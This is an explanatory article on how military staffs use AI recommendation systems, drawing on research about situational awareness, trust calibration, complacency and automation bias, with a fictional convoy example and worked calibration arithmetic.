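# Situational awareness, trust calibration and unity of effort in staffs that use AI recommendation systems

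## What do situational awareness, trust calibration and unity of effort mean in a staff?

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information, plan and coordinate for a commander. Many staffs now use recommendation systems, which are software that proposes a judgment or an action, such as a target or a supply route, for a person to accept, change or reject. Three older ideas help describe how well staffs use these systems. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its performance on the task at hand. Unity of effort is coordination toward common objectives among people who may answer to different commanders. Researchers developed the first two ideas largely by studying individuals and small crews in cockpits and control rooms. The third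 comes from military doctrine.

### The staff and its cells

No commander can personally follow the fuel, the enemy, the roads and the artillery of a large force, so the staff divides the work among cells. The US Army sorts the work into "warfighting functions": command and control, movement and manoeuvre, intelligence, fires (artillery and other attack from a distance), sustainment (including supply, maintenance and medical care) and protection. Each functional cell handles one function. Integrating cells work across functions, and each covers a different period. The current operations cell runs the fight under way, the future operations cell prepares what follows it, and the plans cell works furthest ahead.

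Even a headquarters whose main business is supply divides the work of a single delivery among several sections. According to the U.S. Army's *Functional and integrating cells within sustainment brigade staffs*, the operations officer is in charge of the movement, fires and protection cells, while a separate support operations section oversees supply to outside units and prepares long-term plans.

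How much one staff cell knows about another's work depends a good deal on where people sit. Manougian (2025), in *Staff Integration for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, describes an exercise in which the future-operations planners of the US 1st Armored Division worked inside the fires cell, near the targeting officer. They coordinated easily with fires, but their plans sometimes focused on manoeuvre and fires at the expense of everything else. The division's logistics chief wanted a planner in each of the three integrating cells but could spare only one. This is an officer's account of one exercise, and it does not measure the quality of the plans. But Manougian adds that the Army's Mission Command Training Program found the same gap in future-operations cells across divisions. He partly blames the Army's manual, which specifies who belongs in the current-operations cell but is vague about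 the other two. Staffs that adopt software therefore often have cells that already plan with incomplete information.

### From mission to order

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, usually shortened to MDMP. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, reported that the Army had moved it that year into a dedicated planning manual, FM 5-0. Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning*, set out its seven steps:

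1. Receipt of mission: the headquarters alerts the staff, works out how much time it has to plan and gathers documents and tools.
2. Mission analysis: the staff assembles the critical facts and assumptions and proposes a mission statement.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts candidate plans, which the Army calls courses of action, and checks that each fits the available time, space and resources.
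4. Course of action analysis: the staff wargames each candidate, stepping through the operation against what the enemy could do.
5. Course of action comparison: the staff weighs the candidates against one another.
6. Course of action approval: the commander settles on one.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the order that directs subordinate units and informs adjacent ones.

In practice staffs repeat steps, changing a candidate plan after a wargame exposes a flaw and then wargaming it again. The work can take days or weeks. Each staff member tracks the information that matters to one function, judges how it affects the candidate plans and uses that judgment in a recommendation. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from operations and exercises, warns that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".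 This happens because an assumption from mission analysis carries into every candidate plan, and then into the wargame that should test those plans. Staffs struggle with this process unaided, and the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook of best practices, is an attempt to reverse negative trends that observers saw in training exercises.

### Where software enters

In 2022 Kase and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Army's research laboratory, wrote that the process incorporated no AI guidance, but they described tools in development. The Army's Automated Planning Framework helps a staff draft a plan and later compares planned with actual progress. Simple Yeho, a laboratory testbed, maps elevation, lines of sight, obstacles, foliage, roads and towns and displays AI-suggested routes between two points. The paper argues for building such interfaces but reports no test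 of whether a staff plans better with them.

By 2024 many products were on the market. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American products and proposals and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, prediction, and planning and execution. These categories roughly match software that describes, predicts or recommends. Software that describes can map friendly and enemy forces or spot odd ship movements. Software that predicts can forecast equipment failure, political unrest or the chance that a plan succeeds. Software that recommends can pair weapons with targets, plan resupply and generate courses of action.

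Descriptions, predictions and recommendations each need a different check. A staff can compare a description with the current situation, for instance by sending someone to look. It can score a prediction only after the event, and some predictions will never be reliable. Probasco and colleagues contrast the path of a ballistic missile, which follows known physical laws, with the question of where an enemy will move. A recommendation usually contains a description, a prediction and a preference, such as how much extra risk an hour saved is worth, and it can fail on any of the three. A route planner with good data about the roads can still recommend the wrong route if it puts speed first when the commander wants safety.

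Commercial products blur these distinctions. Palantir's AIP, for example, merges data to support both a commander's awareness and the identification of targets. US forces have already used another of the company's products, the Maven Smart System, in war. Probasco and colleagues worry most about demonstrations of large language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to vehicles through one chat window. An officer who has watched such a tool summarise reports well has learned very little about how well it drafts courses of action, and the chat window looks the same for both tasks.

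### A convoy and two roads

A fictional example will help to keep the terms apart. It is an illustration and carries no weight as evidence.

A headquarters must get forty trucks of fuel and ammunition from a depot to a forward brigade by six in the morning. The trucks can take the river road, which crosses a bridge, or the hill road, which has no bridge but takes two hours longer. At six in the evening a recommendation system proposes the river road to the intelligence, logistics, plans and fires cells. Its record of the bridge is three days old. Since then a flood has cracked one of the piers, and an engineer patrol reported the crack by radio that afternoon. The report is in a message log that the system does not read.

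### Situational awareness: individual, team and shared

The most widely used account of situational awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. Perception means noticing the elements that matter, as when an intelligence sergeant in the convoy headquarters reads the log and sees the patrol's report of a cracked pier. Comprehension means understanding what those elements mean for the task, as when a logistics officer realises that the bridge will no longer carry a loaded fuel truck. Projection means anticipating what follows, as when a plans officer foresees forty trucks queuing on the near bank at daybreak, in view of enemy drones, and a forward brigade short of fuel by noon.

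Each level builds on the one before, and a person can stop at any of them. The sergeant may read the report and file it, because bridge loads are not her field. A display therefore cannot supply awareness by itself. A common operational picture, the display of forces, events and plans that several cells share, can show everybody a bridge symbol, but someone still has to work out what it means for fuel trucks.

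Endsley defined team situational awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. By that standard, the convoy staff fails if the logistics officer does not know about the pier, even if the sergeant does. Shared situational awareness is narrower. It is agreement among members on the parts of the situation that their tasks have in common. The fires and logistics cells both need the same route and crossing time, but the fires cell does not need the trucks' maintenance records, and the logistics cell does not need to know the ammunition types for the guns.

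A staff can share a view that is wrong, though. If four cells all believe the bridge is sound when it isn't, that may well be worse than if they disagreed, because a disagreement would at least give somebody a reason to check.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

John Lee and Katrina See, in a 2004 review that much of the later literature builds on, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Some philosophers and computer scientists object to applying the word to machines. They argue that trust in the ordinary sense includes a belief in the other party's goodwill, and software has none. One version of the objection holds that people should engineer AI for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence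 think tank RUSI, report this dispute and define trust more narrowly, as positive expectations about a system's performance, with no assumption about its motives. They still include vulnerability, because trust matters only where there is risk. This narrower definition is enough for a staff's purposes.

Trust in this sense describes a person, while trustworthiness describes how well the system does a given task under given conditions. Reliance is what the person then does with the output. These three do not always match. A logistics officer with ten minutes left before the order goes out may use a recommended route she doubts because she has no time to work out another. Her answer on a questionnaire would show low trust and her behaviour would show full reliance, so a study cannot measure one and infer the other from it.

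Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads to misuse, which means relying on the system where it is likely to fail. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the capabilities, and it leads to disuse, which means neglecting help that would have been good.

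A single overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose the route system finds a passable road 90 times in 100 in dry weather and 70 times in 100 after floods, and that half of all convoys move after floods. An officer who always expects the average, 80 in 100, undertrusts the system in dry weather and overtrusts it after floods. He lacks what Lee and See called resolution, the degree to which trust changes with capability. They also described specificity, which is whether a person's trust attaches to a particular component or moment rather than to the system as a whole. An officer with specific trust would rely on the system's road distances but question its bridge data, especially the day after heavy rain.

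Nor can one outcome settle whether trust was calibrated. A convoy may get across a cracked bridge by luck.

### Complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers have named several mistakes that people make with automation. One is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Laboratory experiments have produced complacency with automation that is usually right. But if a system errs once in ten thousand cases, its errors do little harm and a check takes an hour, skipping the check is reasonable. Calling a staff complacent therefore requires some idea of how much checking was warranted, which is often harder to establish than the fact that someone missed an error.

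Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It concerns decisions more than monitoring. An omission error occurs when, for example, nobody asks about a bridge because the system gave no warning about it. If the system recommends the river road and the staff sends trucks that way despite a patrol report that contradicts the recommendation, that is a commission error. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, lists automation bias among the human biases that operators of these systems need to understand, especially under stress. It also describes an organisational counterpart, in which a headquarters may rely on a tool because it seems easy to use and then make hasty or under-resourced decisions based on abilities the tool does not have.

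The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even though the evidence shows it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed the human forecaster. In the convoy headquarters, an officer who has ignored the system since he saw it choose one bad road last winter would be an example. An officer who rejects the river road because of the patrol's report is not, because he has a reason that applies to this bridge.

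### Unity of effort and unity of command

US joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, defines unity of effort as coordination and cooperation toward common objectives, even when the participants are not in the same command or organisation. Unity of command means that all forces operate under a single responsible commander who has the authority to direct them in pursuit of a common purpose. A headquarters can establish unity of command by naming a commander, but unity of effort depends on what people do day by day.

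The distinction matters most where no one has authority over everyone, as in a disaster response or a coalition. In a quick-reference sheet, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that the Defense Department has had only "intermittent success" in collaborative planning with other agencies and foreign partners. The sheet lists four principles of unity of effort. The first is a common understanding of the situation, which is almost the same as shared situational awareness. The second is a common vision, with common goals and objectives.

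Unity of command and unity of effort can each exist without the other. The four cells in the convoy headquarters serve one commander, so they have unity of command, but they can still work against each other if the logistics cell plans for one road and the fires cell plans for the other. Suppose also that the bridge belongs to an allied force whose engineers are free to close it. The headquarters can't give those engineers orders, but it can coordinate with them if someone thinks to call them and both sides mean the same bridge.

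### How a wrong route becomes a fact

At 6:15 the logistics cell accepts the river road and enters it on the shared map. The intelligence cell sees the entry and moves its one drone to watch that road. The plans cell adds a 3 a.m. river crossing to the draft order. The fires cell prepares artillery to protect the river road and, since nobody will be on the hill road, lifts its restrictions on firing there.

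By eight o'clock four documents name the river road, all relying on one three-day-old bridge record. The logistics cell took the route from the system, and the other cells took it from logistics. An officer who has doubts and checks with the other cells will find three in agreement and will probably feel reassured. The fires officer trusted the logistics cell and never decided whether to trust the software. The map entry had no note that the route was unchecked. When the staff wargames the plan, it plays out an ambush on the river road but does not ask whether the bridge will stand.

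Poor calibration in one cell has thus given the staff a false shared picture, and good coordination has spread the error faster than a disorganised staff could have. Calibration also depends on shared knowledge. Only the sergeant who read the patrol's report has solid grounds to distrust this recommendation, and the logistics cell needed her knowledge to calibrate its trust. Her cell's job is now to watch the road for the enemy, so nobody asks her whether the road is usable.

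Sound judgment in one cell would not have been enough either. Suppose the logistics officer hears about the pier at midnight, rightly rejects the recommendation and sends the trucks by the hill road, but does not change the map. His trust in the system is well calibrated, but the fires cell still believes it is free to fire on the road his trucks are using.

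## Why do people stop checking automation that is usually right?

Suppose the route system in the convoy headquarters had proposed a good road every night for a month before it proposed the river road. The logistics officer would have had plenty of other work and little reason to expect trouble. People in his position check less, an effect experimenters have produced in laboratories since the early 1990s. They disagree about what causes it and, since nobody can check everything, about how often it is a mistake. Almost all of the classic experiments put one person in front of one screen, so they provide limited evidence about a headquarters with several cells.

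### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine caught some malfunctions, and the person had to catch the rest.

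The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than people with varying reliability.

High accuracy alone does not explain the result, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. More likely, people stop checking when performance is steady, whether good or bad, because checking teaches them nothing new, while varying performance gives them a reason to continue.

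When monitoring was their only task, people caught automation failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. They missed failures when they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel.

### An aid that helped overall and still caused errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked in a 1999 paper whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. Skitka describes the experiment in full in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each spent a little over an hour on simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond.

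The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six that needed a response, allowing omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, allowing commission errors. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could have resolved any conflict by glancing at another part of the same screen.

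Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's detection rate at 65%, but these averages give 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design, although the totals favour the aid.

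| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The top row and the totals come directly from Skitka, and the two middle rows are calculated from her averages by subtraction. The aid helped its users catch about eleven more events but led them to miss about six others. That is a net benefit unless the missed events matter more than about 1.8 times as much as the extra ones caught. In a cockpit, the events that the warning system misses could easily be the more serious ones.

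The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so it cannot show whether the attitude or the errors came first. The students who used the aid did not find the work any easier or steer any better than the unaided group.

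Professional experience does not reliably prevent these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the software was wrong, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

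### Competition for attention

Researchers had usually treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of decision making. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention is central to each. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they watch whatever seems to need attention. An automated task that is going well seems to need very little. If the automation then misses a fault, they are looking elsewhere. If it gives a wrong instruction, they may follow it without checking the gauge. Usually nothing bad happens, so they have no reason to change the habit.

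The review found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, which fits the 1993 result. It also found that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent this. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, automation bias also tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when users are not told how confident the system is in each case.

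Competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in medical work where people had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. In a separate experiment, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs with a simulated electronic system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey's account can be extended to cover this, because looking something up takes attention even when no other task is waiting. But the explanation would then rest more on effort than on divided attention, and removing other tasks would not solve the problem.

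Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause where there may be several. A reader of medical scans who misses an unmarked tumour may have relied on the software to mark it. He may also have been unable to see the tumour with or without software, in which case telling him to rely on it less will not help. An organisation that calls both cases over-reliance will probably respond with more training or a new procedure, which Alberdi argues do not address every cause. Skitka's comparison avoids this problem for omission errors, since her unaided students caught almost all of the same events.

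### Out of the loop

People who stop following an automated task also tend to lose their grasp of the situation, and are then slow to take over when the automation fails. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, whose three levels of situational awareness are the standard account, studied it with Esin Kiris in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's reasoning, and then made the program fail. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and slow decisions were associated with low situational awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task.

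Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lost skill, poor vigilance and changes in the feedback people receive. They concluded that the most likely one was a shift from active to passive processing of information. In the convoy example, a plans officer who works out a route herself would have to compare roads, and she would remember that the hill road came second and why. An officer who approves the system's route would have seen only a line on a map. If the bridge closes at three in the morning, the first officer already has most of an answer, while the second has to start from nothing. This could happen even if he checked the line carefully, because people remember different things from checking a route than from working one out.

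This suggests a compromise in which the computer does part of the task and the person stays involved in the rest. Endsley and David Kaber explored this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) by dividing control of a changing task between person and computer in various ways. The effects were complicated, and other experiments of the period gave conflicting results on whether a middle level of automation was best.

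### More help and harder failures

To combine such results, researchers needed a way to compare how automated different systems are. The usual method sorts automation by stage: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or reaches a later one. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch give the example of an alarm that names the problem, which is more automated than a general alarm but less automated than one that also advises a response.

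Linda Onnasch and colleagues used this ordering in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls as automation increases. On average, more automation improved routine performance (0.51) but worsened situational awareness (−0.29) and performance after the automation failed (−0.34). The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

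The evidence in this analysis is much stronger for the routine benefit than for the harm. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for awareness. Two-tailed tests would roughly double these to 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the routine benefit, 0.0005, would still be well below it.

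The boundary between analysis and action still matters for a staff, because software that maps enemy units falls under analysis and software that proposes a course of action falls under action. But in these experiments the automation stopped completely, and the person had to do the task by hand. A recommendation system can also fail by proposing a bad plan that looks like its good ones, and then the staff has no signal that it should take over.

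### When skipping a check is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to much of this literature. He argued that a person who watches several things at once should look least often at the ones that rarely go wrong, and will inevitably miss some failures as a result. That person is complacent only if he checks less often than an ideal monitor would with the same information and workload.

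The standard can be put as an inequality. A check is worth making when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* is the cost of acting on the error and *c* is the cost of the check, with both costs in the same unit.

Suppose the route system proposes an impassable road one time in 20. A ten-minute call to the engineers would catch four in five of those errors, and a failed convoy causes 50 hours of extra work for the headquarters. The call saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2 hours on average, so the officer should make it. Now suppose the system also proposes the order in which trucks line up at the depot. It gets this wrong once in 1,000 times, a check would catch nine in ten of the errors, and each error takes an hour to fix. The check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × 60 minutes, or about three seconds,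 so an officer who skips it is using his time well.

A low error rate alone does not justify skipping a check. Suppose a system is wrong once in 10,000 times, and a check takes an hour and catches half the errors. The chance that a check catches an error, *p × d*, is 0.0001 × 0.5, so staff would spend an average of 20,000 hours checking for each error they caught, or roughly what ten people work in a year. The check is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing that much work. A wrong fuel receipt would not, but artillery fire on a friendly convoy would, so an hour spent checking the fire mission is justified even though the system is right 9,999 times in 10,000.

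Two of these quantities are easy to get wrong. The chance of catching an error, *d*, depends on where the check gets its information. An officer who confirms the river road by opening the same three-day-old bridge record has no chance of catching the cracked pier (*d* = 0), so that check is not worthwhile however high the stakes are. The error rate, *p*, is hard to know when it is small. If a staff checks 300 recommendations thoroughly and finds no error, it can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. It would need about 30,000 error-free cases, under unchanged conditions, to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A staff that stops checking also stops learning whether the rate has changed, and the inequality omits that loss because it treats each decision separately.

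Moray's objection may apply to Skitka's classic experiment. Six of the 94 instructions were wrong and the gauges were always right, so checking the gauges was worthwhile if following a wrong instruction was more than about 16 times as bad as the effort of a glance. It surely would be for a pilot, but it may not be for a student earning course credit, who loses nothing by pressing the wrong button.

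One result looks more like bias than sensible rationing of attention. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions but missed only 41% of the events it failed to report, even though checking an instruction took less effort. It required one glance at a known moment, whereas catching an unreported event meant watching continually for something that happened about once every eleven minutes.

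### Better advice and less effort

If the benefit of a check falls as *p* falls, people should put in less effort as their software improves. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* summarises an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or to no AI, and told them which kind they had.

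Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application, checked the AI's claims and learned where it was weak. Recruiters with the more accurate AI worked faster and delegated more to it. Dell'Acqua calls the danger "falling asleep at the wheel". He doesn't recommend choosing less accurate AI, and his result gives no reason to expect that the 75% system would outperform one that is almost never wrong. The result also depends on people being able to improve on the AI's recommendations, as these recruiters apparently could.

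The experiment complicates Moray's defence of sparse checking, because the person who does the checking is often not the one harmed by an error. A recruiter spends his own effort reading a résumé closely, while a bad hire mostly harms the employer. Checking less can be rational for the recruiter even when it leaves the firm with too little checking. The problem is worse in staffs. Ringing the engineers takes ten minutes of an officer's busy evening, but if he doesn't ring, the drivers are the ones who reach the cracked bridge.

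### Evidence unseen and evidence overruled

In the examples so far, people who followed a wrong instruction had mostly not looked at the evidence against it. A person might also look at the evidence, understand it and follow the instruction anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In the convoy headquarters, a logistics officer who followed the system's recommendation to send the trucks over the bridge without opening the message log available to him would show the weak form. If he had read the patrol's report of the cracked pier in the log and still sent the trucks because the system recommended it, he would show the strong form.

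Both apply only if the evidence was accessible in practice, meaning that a person with the right expertise for the job could find it and recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. If the log sat on a network that the logistics officer could not access, or if he had forty routes to approve in ten minutes, his error would not count as automation bias on this definition, and the blame would lie with whoever arranged the work.

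The distinction matters because making the patrol's report more prominent would help an officer who never saw it, but do little for one who had read it and overruled it. The classic experiments usually don't show which of these happened. When Skitka's students followed a wrong instruction, they may have ignored the gauge, or they may have looked at it and believed the aid. Skitka recognized this problem and designed further studies that presented people with both kinds of information. Even so, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in 2010 that there was still little evidence on how people weigh the two.

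In Rosbach and colleagues (2025), the main example used by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, both on their own and with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own assessment to a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with an error 38 times (about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates). Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

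Jovchevski and colleagues argue that calibration depends on what the system can do, and that the user's confidence in herself does not change this. This is their answer to the objection that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has good experience of the software is being sensible when she defers to it. In their example, a loan officer is only mildly confident that an applicant is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring software has little data on applicants with irregular incomes like this one, but he defers to its high-risk rating anyway. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the software in this case.

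The loan officer is a convincing case. The pathologists are less convincing, because anyone who follows a better adviser will sometimes give up a correct answer, and doing so doesn't by itself show too much trust. Deferring is excessive if it does more harm than good overall. The 38 harmful changes against 29 helpful ones suggest that it did, but if harmful and helpful changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three.

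An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) gives clearer evidence. Players used a stranger's record to judge whether he would cooperate in a game, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Many players who received the AI-labelled advice therefore acted against the conclusion they had drawn from the evidence.

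Neither experiment used a language-model assistant, so applying the results to one is an inference. The effect may be stronger with such an assistant, because it gives reasons along with its advice, and a hurried reader can mistake reading the reasons for checking them. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, also discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, people trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. But a user can also ask a language-model assistant for sources and test its answers, which Skitka's students could not do with their aid.

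### From one operator to a staff

The experiments on complacency, omission and commission errors, and the out-of-the-loop problem mostly tested individuals, and a few two-person crews, on simple monitoring or navigation tasks. Later studies tested professionals such as pathologists and recruiters, but one at a time, and none of the earlier or later studies measured a staff producing a plan.

Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study the complex ones directly and build principles from what they find. If they are right, a staff can draw little more than hypotheses even from the meta-analysis.

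The basic mechanism seems to apply to staffs too. Staff officers have more tasks competing for their attention than a student with a joystick, and there is no apparent reason to think they learn as much from approving plans as from making them. But the percentages from the experiments should not be applied to staffs. Skitka's students had a few seconds to respond and a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen. A staff may have hours, but its contrary evidence is often incomplete and may be in another cell's message log. More time should make checking easier and scattered evidence should make it harder, and the experiments give no way to tell which matters more. Adding people may also help less than hoped, since two of Skitka's students working together made as many errors as one.

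Organisations also give people reasons unrelated to attention or trust to follow software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Many did not think the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An officer who has to explain decisions only when they depart from the system's recommendations is in much the same position.

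## How closely does military users' trust match a system's accuracy?

People's reported trust in a system can differ from how much they actually rely on it, so researchers have to record both and compare them with how often the system's advice is right. Very few have done this with military users. The most relevant experiment used cadets, and some of its percentages are easy to misread.

### Measuring calibration

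The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire, on which people might rate their trust in a system from one to five. The answers can show whether trust rises with accuracy, but not whether it is at the right level, because nobody knows what accuracy a rating of four should correspond to.

Researchers can also record a person's answer before and after the advice. If a logistics officer picks the hill road, then switches to the river road after the system recommends it, the system has influenced him. If he had picked the river road at first, his final answer would be the same, but the system would not have changed it. Researchers can separate these cases by measuring the switching rate, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. A high rate can be good or bad, because people may be correcting their own mistakes or adopting the system's.

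To find out whether people accept advice more often when it is right, researchers have to know the right answer and count right and wrong advice separately. If a person accepts a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, the difference *a* − *b* measures how well they tell good advice from bad. It is zero for someone who ignores the quality of the advice. Researchers can measure this for aircraft identification, where the right answer is known, but it is much harder for courses of action, because a staff rarely finds out how the rejected plan would have gone.

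### When a more discerning user scores lower

Suppose a person must choose between two options and only one is right. Rejecting wrong advice then always leads to the right choice, and the share of right decisions is

*joint accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)*

where *r* is the share of the system's advice that is right.

The route system might recommend the river road every night and be right on 85 nights in 100. On the other 15 the road is impassable and the trucks should take the hill road. A trusting officer accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. His joint accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40, or about 87%. A sceptical officer accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, for a joint accuracy of 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 80%. An officer who accepts everything scores 85%.

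The sceptical officer is much better at telling good advice from bad, with a gap of 60 percentage points against the trusting officer's 35. He still scores lower than someone who never checks, because he overrules the system on 29 nights in 100 and the system is right on 17 of them. Overruling improves accuracy only when the advice is more likely to be wrong than right, and an officer needs strong evidence to conclude that about a system this good. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the sceptical officer would still score 80%, while the trusting officer would fall to 73%.

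But joint accuracy counts all errors equally, and a column of fuel trucks stuck at a cracked bridge is worse than a needless two-hour detour. The table shows the results over 100 nights if a needless detour counts as one unit of harm and following wrong advice counts as either one unit or ten.

| Policy | Right decisions | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if following wrong advice costs 10 |
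|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting officer | 86.75 | 9 | 4.25 | 13.25 | 94.25 |
| Sceptical officer | 80 | 3 | 17 | 20 | 47 |
| Accept everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 150 |
| Always take the hill road | 15 | 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The sceptical officer is the better choice if following wrong advice does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless detour. If it does ten times as much harm, the headquarters would do better to ignore the system and take the hill road every night than to rely on the trusting officer, even though he makes the right choice 87% of the time. If it does more than about 23 times as much harm, always taking the hill road is also better than relying on the sceptical officer.

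So nobody can say which officer relies on the system appropriately without knowing *r*, *a*, *b* and the costs. The formula also makes scepticism look better than it is when there are more than two options, because a staff that rejects a bad course of action still has to find a good one.

### Nine thousand civilians and an unidentified aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured switching on a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and with some features partly or completely hidden.

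In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among advisers that had completed testing, they followed human analysts most, but when testing was still under way, they were more willing to follow the AI than the human.

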